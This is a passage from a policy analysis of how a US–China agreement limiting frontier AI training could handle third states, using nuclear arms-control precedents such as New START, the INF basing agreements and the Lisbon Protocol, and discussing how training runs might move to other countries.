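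A network with two hubs would need between 3 and 21 agreements for the number of hosts likely by 2028, so it is too strong to say that the number of agreements alone makes pairwise verification unmanageable as states join. A harder problem is whether states would accept the evidence that such a sparse network gives them.

### Why assurance does not pass along a chain

Even if state A trusts its check of B, and B trusts its check of C, A still lacks evidence it trusts about C. Suppose China inspects the United States, the United States inspects the UAE, and China and the UAE have no agreement. Chinese inspectors would see American data centres but would know about Emirati ones only from American reports. Under the preliminary US–UAE deal, American firms would receive about four-fifths of the chips, so China would be relying on the US government to report violations that American firms might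 well have committed.

The problem remains even if B is fairly honest. Suppose American inspectors would detect a forbidden run in the UAE 80 per cent of the time, and Washington would report 70 per cent of the violations it found to Beijing. China would then learn of 56 per cent of violations. If Washington reported nothing, China couldn't tell whether the inspectors had found nothing or Washington had kept a violation quiet to protect a partner or an intelligence source.

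With ten states and one hub, the states in 36 of the 45 pairs have only this indirect evidence about each other. A second hub reduces the number to 28, all of them pairs of third states. The United States and China would then each have direct evidence about every other state, which is a strong reason to prefer two hubs to one.

The remaining pairs can still matter. In 1963 the Swedish prime minister, Tage Erlander, told the United States that his country could develop nuclear weapons fairly quickly and that its decision would depend on whether West Germany acquired them. Sweden needed assurance about West Germany, another state without nuclear weapons. Verdier accordingly treats nuclear proliferation as many local rivalries between pairs of states. If AI became similarly important to regional power, two rival third states might not be satisfied with assurances through Washington or Beijing.

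An inspectorate is still an intermediate link, but every member shares the same one. The nuclear powers that founded the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) cannot observe compliance directly, so in Verdier's account they depend on imperfect reports from inspectors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Unlike B, the agency is at least not one member's ally or rival. How much states trust it depends on who controls its budget and staff and on whether it can publish findings that a powerful member dislikes.

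Powerful states would probably keep checking for themselves even with a common inspectorate. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, has the common body pass information such as declarations, monitoring data and inspection results to the United States and China to support their own verification. The commentary notes that members' intelligence helped the IAEA with Iran's undeclared enrichment and led it to demand a special inspection in North Korea. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) predicts that governments would still use their intelligence agencies to look for cheating even if chips themselves enforced the rules. An inspectorate would therefore replace many pairwise inspections but not much of the pairwise spying.

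Attestation partly avoids the chain, because A can check a signed statement from a chip in C without asking B. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that such statements work across borders once all the parties recognise the signer, its key infrastructure and a common policy for checking signatures. Twenty states could check the same signature as easily as two, but they would all have to trust whoever controls the keys.

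### When states choose bilateral or multilateral treaties

Governments don't always weigh these costs before choosing a form of treaty. Blum (2008), in *Bilateralism, Multilateralism, and the Architecture of International Law*, observes that the preference for one form often comes from an instinctive association with a political school or a bureaucracy. Thompson and Verdier instead try to explain the choice by efficiency. In their model, a "founder" (one state or a small group acting together) offers each prospective member something in return for joining a regime.

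The founder faces two kinds of waste. Each separate contract adds transaction costs for negotiating it, monitoring compliance and renegotiating it later. A single treaty avoids this repetition but gives every member the same terms, which have to be generous enough for the most reluctant one. The other members then receive more than they needed, an excess that Thompson and Verdier call the "member surplus".

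Suppose five states would join in return for concessions worth 1, 2, 2, 3 and 10, and every contract costs 2 to negotiate and maintain. A single treaty has to offer each of them 10, so it costs 52. Five separate contracts cost 28. The founder does best by combining a common treaty worth 2, which three states accept, with individual deals for the other two, at a total cost of 25. If the fifth state's membership is worth less than 12 to the founder, the founder is better off leaving that state out.

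The model predicts a multilateral treaty when only transaction costs are high, and bilateral treaties when only the member surplus is high. When both are high, it predicts a mixture, with more states left outside. Thompson and Verdier find that human rights treaties are multilateral and investment treaties are bilateral, as expected, and that trade and climate have a mixture of the two. They chose these four cases to illustrate the theory and judged for themselves whether transaction costs and the member surplus were high or low in each, so the fit is weaker evidence than a statistical test would be.

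In this model, bilateralism means that one founder signs an agreement with each member, as in a hub-and-spoke arrangement, so transaction costs grow with the number of members. If 100 states all negotiated with each other instead, they would need 4,950 negotiations. Tailored deals are therefore much easier to justify when one or two strong states make them all than when every pair of states needs its own.

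Tailoring also requires the founder to know what each state would accept. If the founder doesn't, every state has a reason to claim that joining would be a large sacrifice, and the founder ends up giving many of them its most generous terms. Thompson and Verdier conclude that a uniform offer then works better. A government negotiating over its data centres would know better than Washington or Beijing how much it valued them, and could exaggerate that value.

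Other explanations give more weight to politics. In *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Institutional Choice*, De Bièvre and van Ommeren (2021) trace the preference for bilateral trade deals to firms that sell differentiated products and benefit from segmented markets. Another explanation is that powerful states choose bilateral talks because they have more leverage over one partner than over a group. Thompson and Verdier accept that this happens but reply that powerful states would then always divide their partners, and they don't. They also cite the political scientist Thomas Rixen, who argues that bilateral bargaining suits disputes over who gets what only if the bargain doesn't affect third parties. AI limits would often affect third parties, because a limit in one state can push training into another.

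By Thompson and Verdier's criteria, AI verification has high transaction costs, since states have reasons to cheat and a secret training run is hard to observe. The member surplus would also be high, because a state planning a 5 GW campus gives up much more than one with a single supercomputer, and a dangerous model trained in either state could harm everyone. The theory therefore points to a common treaty, with individual deals for the most reluctant hosts and some states staying outside it.

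The NPT developed in this way. In Verdier's account, countries such as Mexico and Peru joined on the treaty's own terms, while many allies of the two superpowers joined because they also had security guarantees. The superpowers mostly made these side deals with their own allies and clients, so a country rarely needed one from both. States that refused risked losing access to nuclear material and technology. Israel, India and Pakistan stayed out anyway, and North Korea joined but later withdrew.

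## Third states in US–Soviet and US–Russian arms treaties

The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, limited their long-range nuclear weapons through two-party treaties that did not cover the arsenals of Britain, France and China. Negotiators still had to consider those countries and the allies that hosted American or Soviet missiles. The negotiators mostly asked very little of third states, and instead wrote rules about what the two parties could do with or through them.

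### New START's checks between two parties

The United States and Russia signed the New Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (New START) in 2010. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, each side could make 18 short-notice inspections a year. Ten were "Type One" inspections of operating bases, where inspectors chose a missile and counted its warheads. The host could cover the warheads to hide their design, as long as inspectors could still count them. The other eight were "Type Two" inspections of sites that held only weapons not in service.

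Between inspections, the two states relied on notifications. They kept a common database of the number, type and location of their weapons, and every missile and bomber had its own identifier. Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled missile left the factory at Votkinsk, which helped American satellites track it. This system is close to the chip register that researchers propose for AI, although a single large data centre holds far more chips than either country had missiles.

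Both governments used these rights heavily. By February 2018, seven years after the treaty entered into force, the Arms Control Association counted 252 inspections and more than 14,700 notifications, or almost six notifications a day. The inspection total equals 18 a year for each state, so both seem to have used their full allowance.

A Bilateral Consultative Commission dealt with ambiguities and could adjust the procedures without a formal amendment. Other countries were not members and saw little of the evidence. Each party could publish the other's total numbers, but it needed the other's agreement to release site diagrams, coordinates or most of what its inspectors had learned. French or Chinese officials therefore had to judge Russia's compliance from their own intelligence or from what Washington told them.

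### Bans on using other countries, and the British exception

A two-party limit is easy to evade if a party can put its extra weapons in a friendly country. In the SALT II treaty of 1979, which never entered into force, the United States and the Soviet Union made a general promise not to circumvent its limits "through any other state or states, or in any other manner". NATO governments worried that this promise might stop the United States from sharing technology with them, and the US government assured them that existing cooperation would continue.

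Later negotiators wrote narrower rules. Under the *New START Treaty*, neither party could base its strategic weapons outside its national territory or transfer them to a third party. Submarines could still visit foreign ports, and heavy bombers could go abroad temporarily if the other side received notice. START I, the 1991 treaty that New START replaced, had a similar rule, which required notice if bombers stayed abroad for more than 30 days. *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Annex on Agreed Statements*, an American commentary on START I, adds that the two states might agree to visit a foreign site to clear up a doubt, but neither had a right to a visit.

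The transfer ban had one exception, for cooperation already under way with a third state when the parties signed. For the United States, this meant its cooperation with Britain. According to *New START ABA*, the US government's commentary on New START, Russian negotiators acknowledged that the United States had long helped Britain maintain its nuclear deterrent and would continue to do so. This help included the sale of Trident II submarine-launched missiles.

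The United States and the Soviet Union had settled the details during the START I talks. In December 1989 the Americans declared that they would accept no limits on their cooperation with Britain and that START did not apply to British forces. In July 1990 they clarified that the United States would treat any missile test-launched from American soil as its own, subject to all the treaty's requirements, while a British missile launched from a British submarine was a matter for Britain. The Soviet chief negotiator said he was satisfied with these assurances.

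In return, the United States had to notify Moscow when it transferred missiles to Britain, even though Britain was not a party to the treaty. Years later, a leaked cable led to claims that Washington had traded British nuclear secrets for New START. The American Conservative's *Wikileaks and the Non-Scandal Regarding New START* quotes the State Department's reply that the duty to notify dated from 1991.

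An AI agreement could borrow the launch rule, so that a British company's training run would count as American if it took place in Texas but not if it took place in Britain. The exception for existing cooperation would be much harder to copy, because Moscow accepted it for one country with a small arsenal, whereas Washington now has AI arrangements with many partners. Under the American commentary, a "pattern of cooperation" is also broader than any particular sale. If the United States claimed its preliminary deal with the UAE as an existing pattern, up to 500,000 advanced chips a year could leave the country under the exception. A transfer ban without exceptions would be unattractive because private firms sell AI chips all over the world, whereas governments own missiles and rarely sell them.

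### Inspections on allied soil

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Many of the American missiles were in Western Europe, and the United States could not admit Soviet inspectors to those countries without their consent. It therefore made a separate agreement with Belgium, West Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. They signed this Basing Country Agreement in Brussels on 11 December, three days after the INF Treaty was signed, according to President Reagan's message to the Senate, *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Message*.

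The five hosts were not parties to the INF Treaty, and the United States and the Soviet Union alone remained legally responsible for carrying it out. In the text published by the U.S. Department of Defense, the hosts agreed to "facilitate the implementation" of American obligations, including inspections on their soil. East Germany and Czechoslovakia were the corresponding hosts on the Soviet side. The Los Angeles Times' *For NATO Allies, Political Relief but Military Concerns* reported that Soviet inspectors would begin arriving 30 days after ratification to count 429 American missiles at bases in Britain, West Germany, Belgium and Italy.

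This arrangement needs fewer agreements than the hub-and-spoke networks counted earlier, in which two hubs and five third states would need ten agreements besides the one between the hubs. The United States was able to cover five hosts with a single agreement because each host only had to admit inspectors. None had to accept a limit on its own forces or judge whether the Soviet Union was complying.

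American data centres abroad are fairly similar to the American missiles abroad that the Basing Country Agreement covered. The United States could promise China access to an American-run site in the UAE if the Emirati government had agreed to admit Chinese inspectors. But the Basing Country Agreement covered only American missiles, and an agreement modelled on it would cover only American equipment. If the Emirati company G42 kept its chips in a separate hall, Chinese inspectors would have no right to look at them.

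The 1987 hosts also had an easier choice than the host of a data centre would. The missiles had to leave within three years, so opening the bases to inspectors helped to end an arrangement that many Europeans disliked. A data centre would stay, and its host would have to admit foreign inspectors for as long as the agreement lasted. The host might also want something in return, such as a guaranteed supply of chips, which the five NATO members did not need.

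### How START I became a five-party treaty

The United States and the Soviet Union signed START I in July 1991, but the Soviet Union broke up before the treaty entered into force, leaving its strategic warheads in Russia and three other countries. The Arms Control Association's *The Lisbon Protocol At a Glance* estimates that 1,900 were in Ukraine, 1,410 in Kazakhstan and 100 in Belarus. These 3,410 warheads were more than half of the 6,000 that START I allowed each side, so a treaty that bound only Russia would have left out a large part of the Soviet arsenal.

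The four successors and the United States signed the Lisbon Protocol on 23 May 1992, which made all five states parties to START I but changed very little else. The four successors took on the Soviet Union's obligations together. The treaty's references to Soviet national territory now meant their combined territory, and they had to arrange among themselves how to meet the limits, admit inspectors everywhere and share the costs. One practical addition required each successor to provide a line from an inspection site on its territory to the American embassy in its own capital. The working languages were English and Russian.

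START I let American inspectors treat four countries much as they would have treated one. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that the treaty allowed 28 inspections a year across 70 sites in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. The four countries shared this quota, and none had to negotiate its own allowance with Washington. New START allowed 18 inspections a year across 35 sites, all in Russia. Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* explains that a Type One inspection combined two kinds of visit that had been separate under START I. If each Type One inspection is counted as two, New START's ten Type One and eight Type Two inspections also make 28, so the number of inspections per site about doubled once the treaty covered a single country again.

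Two uncommon circumstances made this expansion possible. First, the new parties inherited weapons that the treaty already covered, so the Soviet ceiling stayed the same and nobody had to decide on a fair limit for Kazakhstan, for example. Second, three of the four agreed to give up their share, which would leave only two nuclear-armed states in the five-party treaty. They promised in the protocol to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty as states without nuclear weapons, and in separate letters to President Bush they undertook to eliminate the strategic weapons on their territory within seven years.

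Even with these advantages, bringing START I into force took time. Belarus made its promise conditional on Russia being ready to receive the weapons, and Ukraine's letter reserved the right to consider its own security interests. The US Senate approved the treaty in October 1992, but it did not enter into force until 5 December 1994, two and a half years after the Lisbon Protocol was signed (Federation of American Scientists, 1995).

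The INF Treaty also passed to the Soviet successor states. According to Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*, the United States recognised twelve successors, six of which had sites to inspect. Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan, which had only one site each, chose with the other parties' agreement not to attend the treaty's commission or take part in inspections, leaving four active successors. This supports the earlier guess that a country with one large data centre might accept inspectors without wanting to send any.

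The Lisbon Protocol is a weak precedent for bringing new AI powers into a US–China agreement. It would fit if a party broke up, or if a third state agreed to give up frontier-scale computing. India or the UAE would more likely want to join in order to keep their data centres, and the parties would have to negotiate new terms of accession with them.

### Disputes over the countries left out

The British exception settled what the United States could give Britain, but not whether British weapons should count in the US–Soviet balance. Soviet planners could reasonably add British and French missiles to the American total, since all three countries belonged to the same alliance. When the two superpowers agreed on their first limits on strategic missiles in 1972, the Soviet Union claimed a right to build more submarines if America's allies did so, and the United States rejected the claim.

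The issue came up again in the INF talks that began in 1981. *Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*, a history of the negotiations, describes a Soviet proposal to limit each side to 300 medium-range missiles and nuclear-capable aircraft, with British and French forces counting towards the Western total. If Britain and France had 150 such weapons, for example, the United States could have kept only 150, and its limit would have fallen by one for each weapon an ally added. The United States preferred a "zero option" that would eliminate this class of missile. The Soviet delegation walked out on 23 November 1983, and there were no INF negotiations in 1984, according to the U.S. State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)*.

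Allied forces were only one of the disagreements, so they were not the sole cause of the lost year. The 1987 treaty followed the zero option and did not limit British and French forces. The Soviet Union dropped a demand it had pressed for years, which suggests that it could accept those forces if it got something valuable in return.

The zero option later put the United States at a disadvantage to China, which was not a party and could build the missiles that Washington and Moscow had given up. While the limit was zero, any Chinese missile of this type gave China a capability that the United States lacked. American officials raised this repeatedly in the years before February 2019, when the United States gave six months' notice that it would withdraw. The official reason was a Russian missile that Washington said broke the treaty, and it is hard to tell how much China influenced the decision.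 If Russia had complied, the treaty might have survived China's build-up for some time longer.

In 2020 the Trump administration demanded that China join the talks on what would follow New START. China refused to attend, arguing, as it still does, that its arsenal was much smaller than the American and Russian arsenals. The United States and Russia then extended New START for five years in February 2021 without China.

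An equal ceiling of 1,550 deployed warheads would have let China expand its arsenal considerably, so its objection is less about numbers than it first appears. China would also have had to reveal where its weapons were and admit inspectors, and a small arsenal depends more on secrecy than a large one does. It might also have expected pressure for lower limits later. A third state with one or two data centres could object to an AI agreement on similar grounds, because it would have to show foreigners what its computers were doing even if it planned no run above the FLOP limit.

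### The end of New START

New START broke down over a dispute between its two parties. According to the Arms Control Association, Russia refused inspections over complaints about reciprocal access, then called off a consultative commission meeting planned for November 2022, citing American conduct over the war in Ukraine. In January 2023 the US State Department reported that it could not certify Russian compliance. On 21 February President Putin announced that Russia was suspending the treaty and said that any future talks would have to take account of the British and French arsenals, which Soviet negotiators had first raised fifty years earlier.

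In September 2025 Russia offered to observe New START's central limits for one year after the treaty ended. The United States did not respond, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. It was the last nuclear arms pact between the two countries (The Brandon Sun, *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks*, 2026). President Trump has said he wants a "modernized" agreement that includes China.

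The three leaders met together for the first time in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they reaffirmed that nobody could win a nuclear war and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They gave no timetable, and their declaration did not mention negotiations on a three-way treaty. Putin acknowledged afterwards that the declaration was not binding and did not set ambitious goals. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said that officials from the three countries would stay in contact. Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, thought the meeting could at best begin a process that might lead to sustained talks.

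The preamble to New START included a "multilateral approach" as a later aim, but so far the attempt to get there has produced less control than the two-party treaty did. If the United States will not accept new limits without China, then China can prevent limits on Russia by declining to join. It isn't certain that Washington insists on China's participation, because it never explained its silence on the Russian offer. Similarly, if the United States and China each refused to limit AI training until every other host had joined, a single reluctant host could block the whole agreement and would have good reason to demand large concessions.

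### When a large imbalance makes exclusion tolerable

A two-party limit can leave out a third state as long as that state is too weak to upset the balance the limit protects. The Brandon Sun reports that China has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia each have more than 5,000. China could double its arsenal and still have less than a quarter as many warheads as either country.

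How high the limit is also matters. Suppose the United States and Russia each hold as many warheads as a treaty allows, China has 600, and American planners want to be able to face both rivals at once.

| Limit for each party | China's 600 as a share of the limit | Russian and Chinese warheads for each American one |
|---|---|---|
| 6,000 (START I) | 10% | 1.1 |
| 1,550 (New START) | 39% | 1.4 |
| 1,000 (hypothetical) | 60% | 1.6 |
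| 600 (hypothetical) | 100% | 2.0 |

These ratios are rough because the Chinese figure covers the whole stockpile, while the treaties counted only certain warheads. But they show why the same arsenal could be a minor concern under START I and a serious one under its successor. As the two parties cut their arsenals, other states' arsenals become harder to ignore. China's growing forces make the problem worse at any given limit.

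Third states have received about 18 per cent of AI compute since 2022, compared with 72 per cent for the United States and 10 per cent for China. Their share is nearly twice China's, whereas the British and French nuclear arsenals were far smaller than the Soviet one. This comparison somewhat overstates the third states' weight, because their compute is spread over many countries that would not act together. But many of them are American partners, and American companies operate a good part of their data centres, so Chinese negotiators would have at least as strong a reason as Soviet negotiators had to ask that allied capacity count on the American side.

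The form of the limit makes a bigger difference. New START limited the total number of weapons, and a country with 1 per cent of the world's warheads could do little to change the balance between the United States and Russia. The usual AI proposal limits the size of a single training run. The largest known run would take roughly 145,000 H100-class chips for 100 days, which is less than 1 per cent of the world's AI compute. A third state with that share in one place could train a model that the United States and China had agreed not to train. Third states together hold 18 per cent, enough for about twenty such runs at once if the owners could link their chips.

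Whether the United States and China can accept leaving out third states depends on what they fear. If each mainly fears that the other will get ahead, they can probably leave out a country that trains one large model but has too few chips left to improve it or run it for many users. Such an agreement might last several years without third states, much as New START did without China. If they fear what the model itself could do, one training run in one excluded country may defeat the agreement's purpose. The nuclear precedent offers little reassurance in that case, because the United States and the Soviet Union supported the Non-Proliferation Treaty to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons to new countries, rather than relying on their two-party treaties.

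New START had a ten-year term, with one possible extension of five years. An AI agreement that could safely ignore third states at signing might be out of date before its first review, because those states may be adding compute about six times as fast within two years.

American law applies to many of the companies building in third states, which gives the two parties an advantage that the Soviet Union lacked with Britain and France. The day after the Shenzhen meeting, according to WGCU, Trump said that he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad and announced penalties for those that tried. If applied strictly, this policy would resemble New START's ban on basing weapons outside national territory, and Washington would not have to negotiate access with many of the host states. It would also conflict with the Gulf deals that his own administration has negotiated. Even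 a complete ban on new building would not affect the many American-run data centres already abroad or sites that other companies own.

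## Moving frontier training to third countries

If the United States and China limited AI training only on their own territory, some of the runs they blocked there would probably move elsewhere. Leakage is the share of a restricted activity that moves outside the restricted territory instead of stopping. If a limit blocked ten planned runs in the two countries and three of them went ahead abroad, leakage would be 30 per cent.

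### Why and how a run would move

A company gains more from moving when more of its competitors stay. If American and Chinese companies all stopped at 10²⁶ FLOP, a company that used three times that much compute to train a model in a third state might have the best product in the world. Its host would have an AI industry that it probably couldn't have built while the leaders were still racing.

A developer can move training abroad fastest by renting a data centre that another company already operates, sending its code and data over a network and copying the finished model back. Setting up a foreign subsidiary takes longer but gives the parent company more control over the site. A third-state government could also fund a new developer with no corporate tie to the United States or China. It would need experienced engineers, and a limit would leave some of them without a project. Chip controls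 have already led one investor in China, quoted in Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*, to worry that talent might leave the country along with the computing power.

A developer could also train a model up to the limit at home and finish training it abroad. An agreement would therefore have to count all the training a model had received, wherever it took place.

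Developers who want to move training to a third country face several obstacles. A new site needs buildings, cooling and a grid connection, which can take years. Just after a limit came into force, developers would therefore mostly compete for existing capacity. Most suitable chips also need American export permission. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* reports that ByteDance and Alibaba applied to put 1.12 million of Nvidia's H200 chips in their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and that the US Commerce Department returned every application without acting on it. China also forbids companies to move private data abroad. The Irish Times' *China’s tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025) reports that developers therefore have to do some work for Chinese clients inside China, such as customising a model with a client's own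 data.

### A run on 35,000 rented chips

Suppose a developer rents 35,000 chips of Nvidia's GB300 class in a third state for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. Each chip can perform about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, and the developer achieves 40 per cent of that in practice. The total is:

35,000 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP

The assumed chip speed is reasonable. US export rules measure chips by total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. ChinaTalk equates 12 million TPP with about 760 H100s. That is roughly 15,800 TPP per H100, or about 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16 bits, so the example treats one GB300 as 2.5 H100s. A rough check using Huawei's chips gives a similar ratio. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's most powerful chip delivers about half the performance of an H100. In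 an essay for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, Feith rates Nvidia's leading chips at five to eight times Huawei's best, which would make them equivalent to 2.5 to 4 H100s.

A run of 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP is 27 times the threshold in the EU's AI Act and a little over half the size of Grok 4's run, the largest known. To match Grok 4, the developer would need about 64,000 chips for 90 days, or the same 35,000 for five and a half months. Grok 4 came out in July 2025 and later models may well have used more, so the example run is probably some way behind the frontier of late 2026. The run would still be a serious breach of a 10²⁶ FLOP limit.

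The 35,000 chips are equivalent to 87,500 H100s. They would need about 73 MW at the density of Colossus 2, and a new site for them would cost about $2.3 billion at the Indiana site's cost per megawatt. Singapore has an estimated 1.6 GW of data centre capacity in more than 70 facilities, according to The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia’s tech ambitions*. The run would therefore fill about three facilities of average size. Larger sites exist nearby. ChinaTalk counts about 700,000 H100-equivalents added between January and October 2026 at sites with probable Chinese tenants in Johor, Malaysia, and on the Indonesian island of Batam, which is eight times what the example needs.

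### Chinese firms' computing in Southeast Asia

Chinese developers already train abroad because of a rule, though it restricts chips rather than the size of training runs. In April 2025 the United States restricted sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. Two people with direct knowledge told the Financial Times, in a report carried by the Irish Times, that training at offshore sites then rose steadily. They named Alibaba and ByteDance among the companies involved. The companies typically leased data centres owned and operated by non-Chinese firms, as American export rules then allowed.

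The same report described DeepSeek as an exception that trained its models in China. That may no longer be true. Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports that former OpenAI researcher Will DePue concluded that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group all developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Nvidia is barred from exporting these chips to China, so the companies would have had to rent or smuggle them. DePue published his findings in a social media post, so they are weaker evidence than the lease arrangements.

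Estimates of how much AI compute China rents abroad are fairly close. ChinaTalk puts it at about a fifth of China's AI compute in November 2026. Counting only compute suitable for training the most advanced models, it puts the share at a third, or roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that has urged tighter controls, estimates nearly a quarter of the total. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, relaying the South China Morning Post, gives the institute's figures as about 1 million H100-equivalents out of 4.6 million, rising to 2.8 million out of 8.8 million by the end of 2027. None of these numbers is firm, and ChinaTalk's own estimate in April was more than a third of China's total.

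About 94 per cent of the overseas compute that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants is at three sites in Johor, Malaysia. An agreement with Malaysia alone would therefore cover most of the known capacity, at least until tenants moved. One consultant told the Hindustan Times that middlemen might lease computing power in Japan or Kazakhstan once American rules closed off Southeast Asia, much as bank deposits have moved from one tax haven to another.

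In November 2026 the Commerce Department extended its export controls to this kind of remote access. Reuters' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* describes Chinese companies that had anticipated new curbs and contacted data centre operators to reserve capacity first. Tencent's president has since admitted that its model training will slow. Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* cites a person familiar with Moonshot, who said the gap between its major releases could grow from six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas computing. Some existing operators have until 17 February 2027 to get permission to continue, so it is too early to tell how much of this training will stop and how much will move again.

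This is good evidence that developers can move large training runs across borders within a year or so, but weaker evidence of how much training would move abroad to escape a US–China agreement. Alibaba and ByteDance went abroad for better chips, and their government had no reason to stop them. Under an agreement, Beijing would have promised to stop them and American inspectors would be checking whether it did, so established Chinese firms should move less training abroad than the present figures suggest.

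### Trump's statement on building abroad

AP's *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries* reports that on 20 November 2026 President Trump threatened "a tremendous tax" on American companies that build AI data centres abroad, "because China will take all of them". He didn't say how he would enforce the policy and admitted that he had not yet told his officials about it.

The legal basis for the tax is unclear. Under the US Constitution only Congress can create a tax, and IBTimes UK's *Can Trump Actually Impose a 'Tremendous Tax' on US Tech Firms* (2026) notes that Trump named no law authorising this one. A tariff might not work either, because tariffs generally apply to imported goods and a data centre in Finland is not an import. Google had announced in September that it would invest €13 billion in Finland over two years, though only part of that is for data centres.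 Three days after Trump's statement, TechRadar's *'We're going to keep it all in this country'* still described the tax as only a threat. No tax, bill or executive order appears to have followed by early December.

If Trump carried out the threat, American companies could still rent overseas sites built by local firms. They might also struggle to find enough sites at home. IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Wants To Ban Us Firms From Building Overseas Data Centres* (2026) cites a count by Ballotpedia, an elections website, in which voters favoured limits on data centres in 53 of 54 local ballot measures.

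### Territory, nationality and hardware

Negotiators could apply a training limit to a place, a company or a chip. A territorial rule would cover every training run inside the United States or China, while a nationality rule would cover American and Chinese developers anywhere in the world. Under a hardware rule, the two governments would allow sales of advanced chips only to buyers that promised to keep to the limit.

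| Developer and location | Territorial rule | Nationality rule | Hardware rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| American firm in the UAE | Missed | Covered | Covered |
| Chinese firm renting in Malaysia | Missed | Covered | Covered |
| Emirati firm renting in Texas | Covered | Missed | Covered |
| Emirati firm at home, new Nvidia chips | Missed | Missed | Covered |
| Emirati firm at home, chips bought before the agreement | Missed | Missed | Probably missed |

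A territorial rule is the easiest to verify, because the United States and China can each admit the other's inspectors without asking anyone else. A nationality rule removes the simplest reason to move training abroad, but officials first have to decide which companies are American or Chinese. The November 2026 rule counts a firm as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China. A similar test in an agreement would cover a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore, but not a company that former ByteDance engineers founded in Dubai with Emirati money. A nationality rule is also harder to verify, because inspectors would need the consent of each host state.

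A hardware rule is the only one of these that restricts third-state developers at home. It works best at the point of sale, when the buyer still needs something from the seller, but governments can try to extend it to chips already installed. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that a foreign data centre now needs authorisation to start providing Chinese firms with large amounts of computing on American-controlled chips, even if it installed the chips earlier. It is unclear whether American law reaches that far. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the Commerce Department used to advise that its rules did not cover the sale of computing capacity as a service. The department had also supported a bill to give it power over such sales. The House of Representatives passed the bill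 by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, but the Senate has not acted.

A hardware rule would also depend much more on the United States than on China, because nearly all the advanced chips that third states buy are American designs. Washington would do most of the enforcement, including against its own partners. If an Emirati firm broke the limit, China would have to trust the United States to cut off a firm that buys from Nvidia and hosts American companies.

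The three rules overlap, and an agreement could use all of them. They would still not cover a third-state developer that trains in its own country on chips it already owns, unless its government agreed to the limit.

### Runs spread across several countries

A developer could also split a run between countries. Suppose the developer in the example divides its 35,000 chips equally among five countries. Each site then needs about 15 MW and performs 5.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the limit were 10²⁶ FLOP per site, all five sites would comply, although the whole run would be 2.7 times the limit. If one site were in Texas and the limit covered only operations on American soil, the United States would count only a fifth of the run.

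The solution is to count the whole training run and attribute it to the developer. The November 2026 rule already does something like this for its own threshold by adding up capacity across "linked data centers" that share computing resources or workloads. Inspectors would still have to find out that the sites were linked. They would need network records or the developer's own logs, probably from several hosts, any of which might refuse to provide them.

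Spreading a run across distant sites also slows it down, because the sites exchange updates more slowly than chips in one building. If this reduced utilisation in the example from 40 to 30 per cent, the run would take 120 days instead of 90, which a determined developer would accept. At 10 per cent it would take almost a year, and the developer would do better to look for a single large site.

### Whether the two powers could prevent leakage alone

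Since American and Chinese companies dominate both frontier models and chip design, the two governments could try to stop leakage without any other signatories. They would hold their own companies to the training limit wherever they train and refuse chips to anyone who exceeded it.

This plan would fail if China sold chips to the states that the United States had cut off, but at present China has few to sell. Feith cites an Institute for Progress estimate that the United States will produce about 6.89 million B300-equivalents in 2026, a unit close to the chip in the example, and Huawei 62,000 to 160,000. Huawei's output would fill only 1.8 to 4.6 clusters of 35,000 chips, and Chinese developers are themselves short of computing power. Memory is the main bottleneck. The Chinese manufacturer CXMT has started to make a type of high-bandwidth memory that South Korean firms began shipping in 2022,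 but only a fifth of its output is usable, according to the Hindustan Times.

Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) gives a more confident Chinese view. Domestic AI chips made up more than 41 per cent of shipments in China in 2025, and Chinese foundries are expanding. The two views are compatible, because the share of shipments in a market already restricted by American controls is a poor measure of total computing power. But China's output will matter more with time. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping the controls, says that China's own factories could not match the computing power of three million H200s until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. That would be enough for about 34 clusters like the one in the example. By then the plan would depend heavily on China keeping its promise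 not to supply violators.

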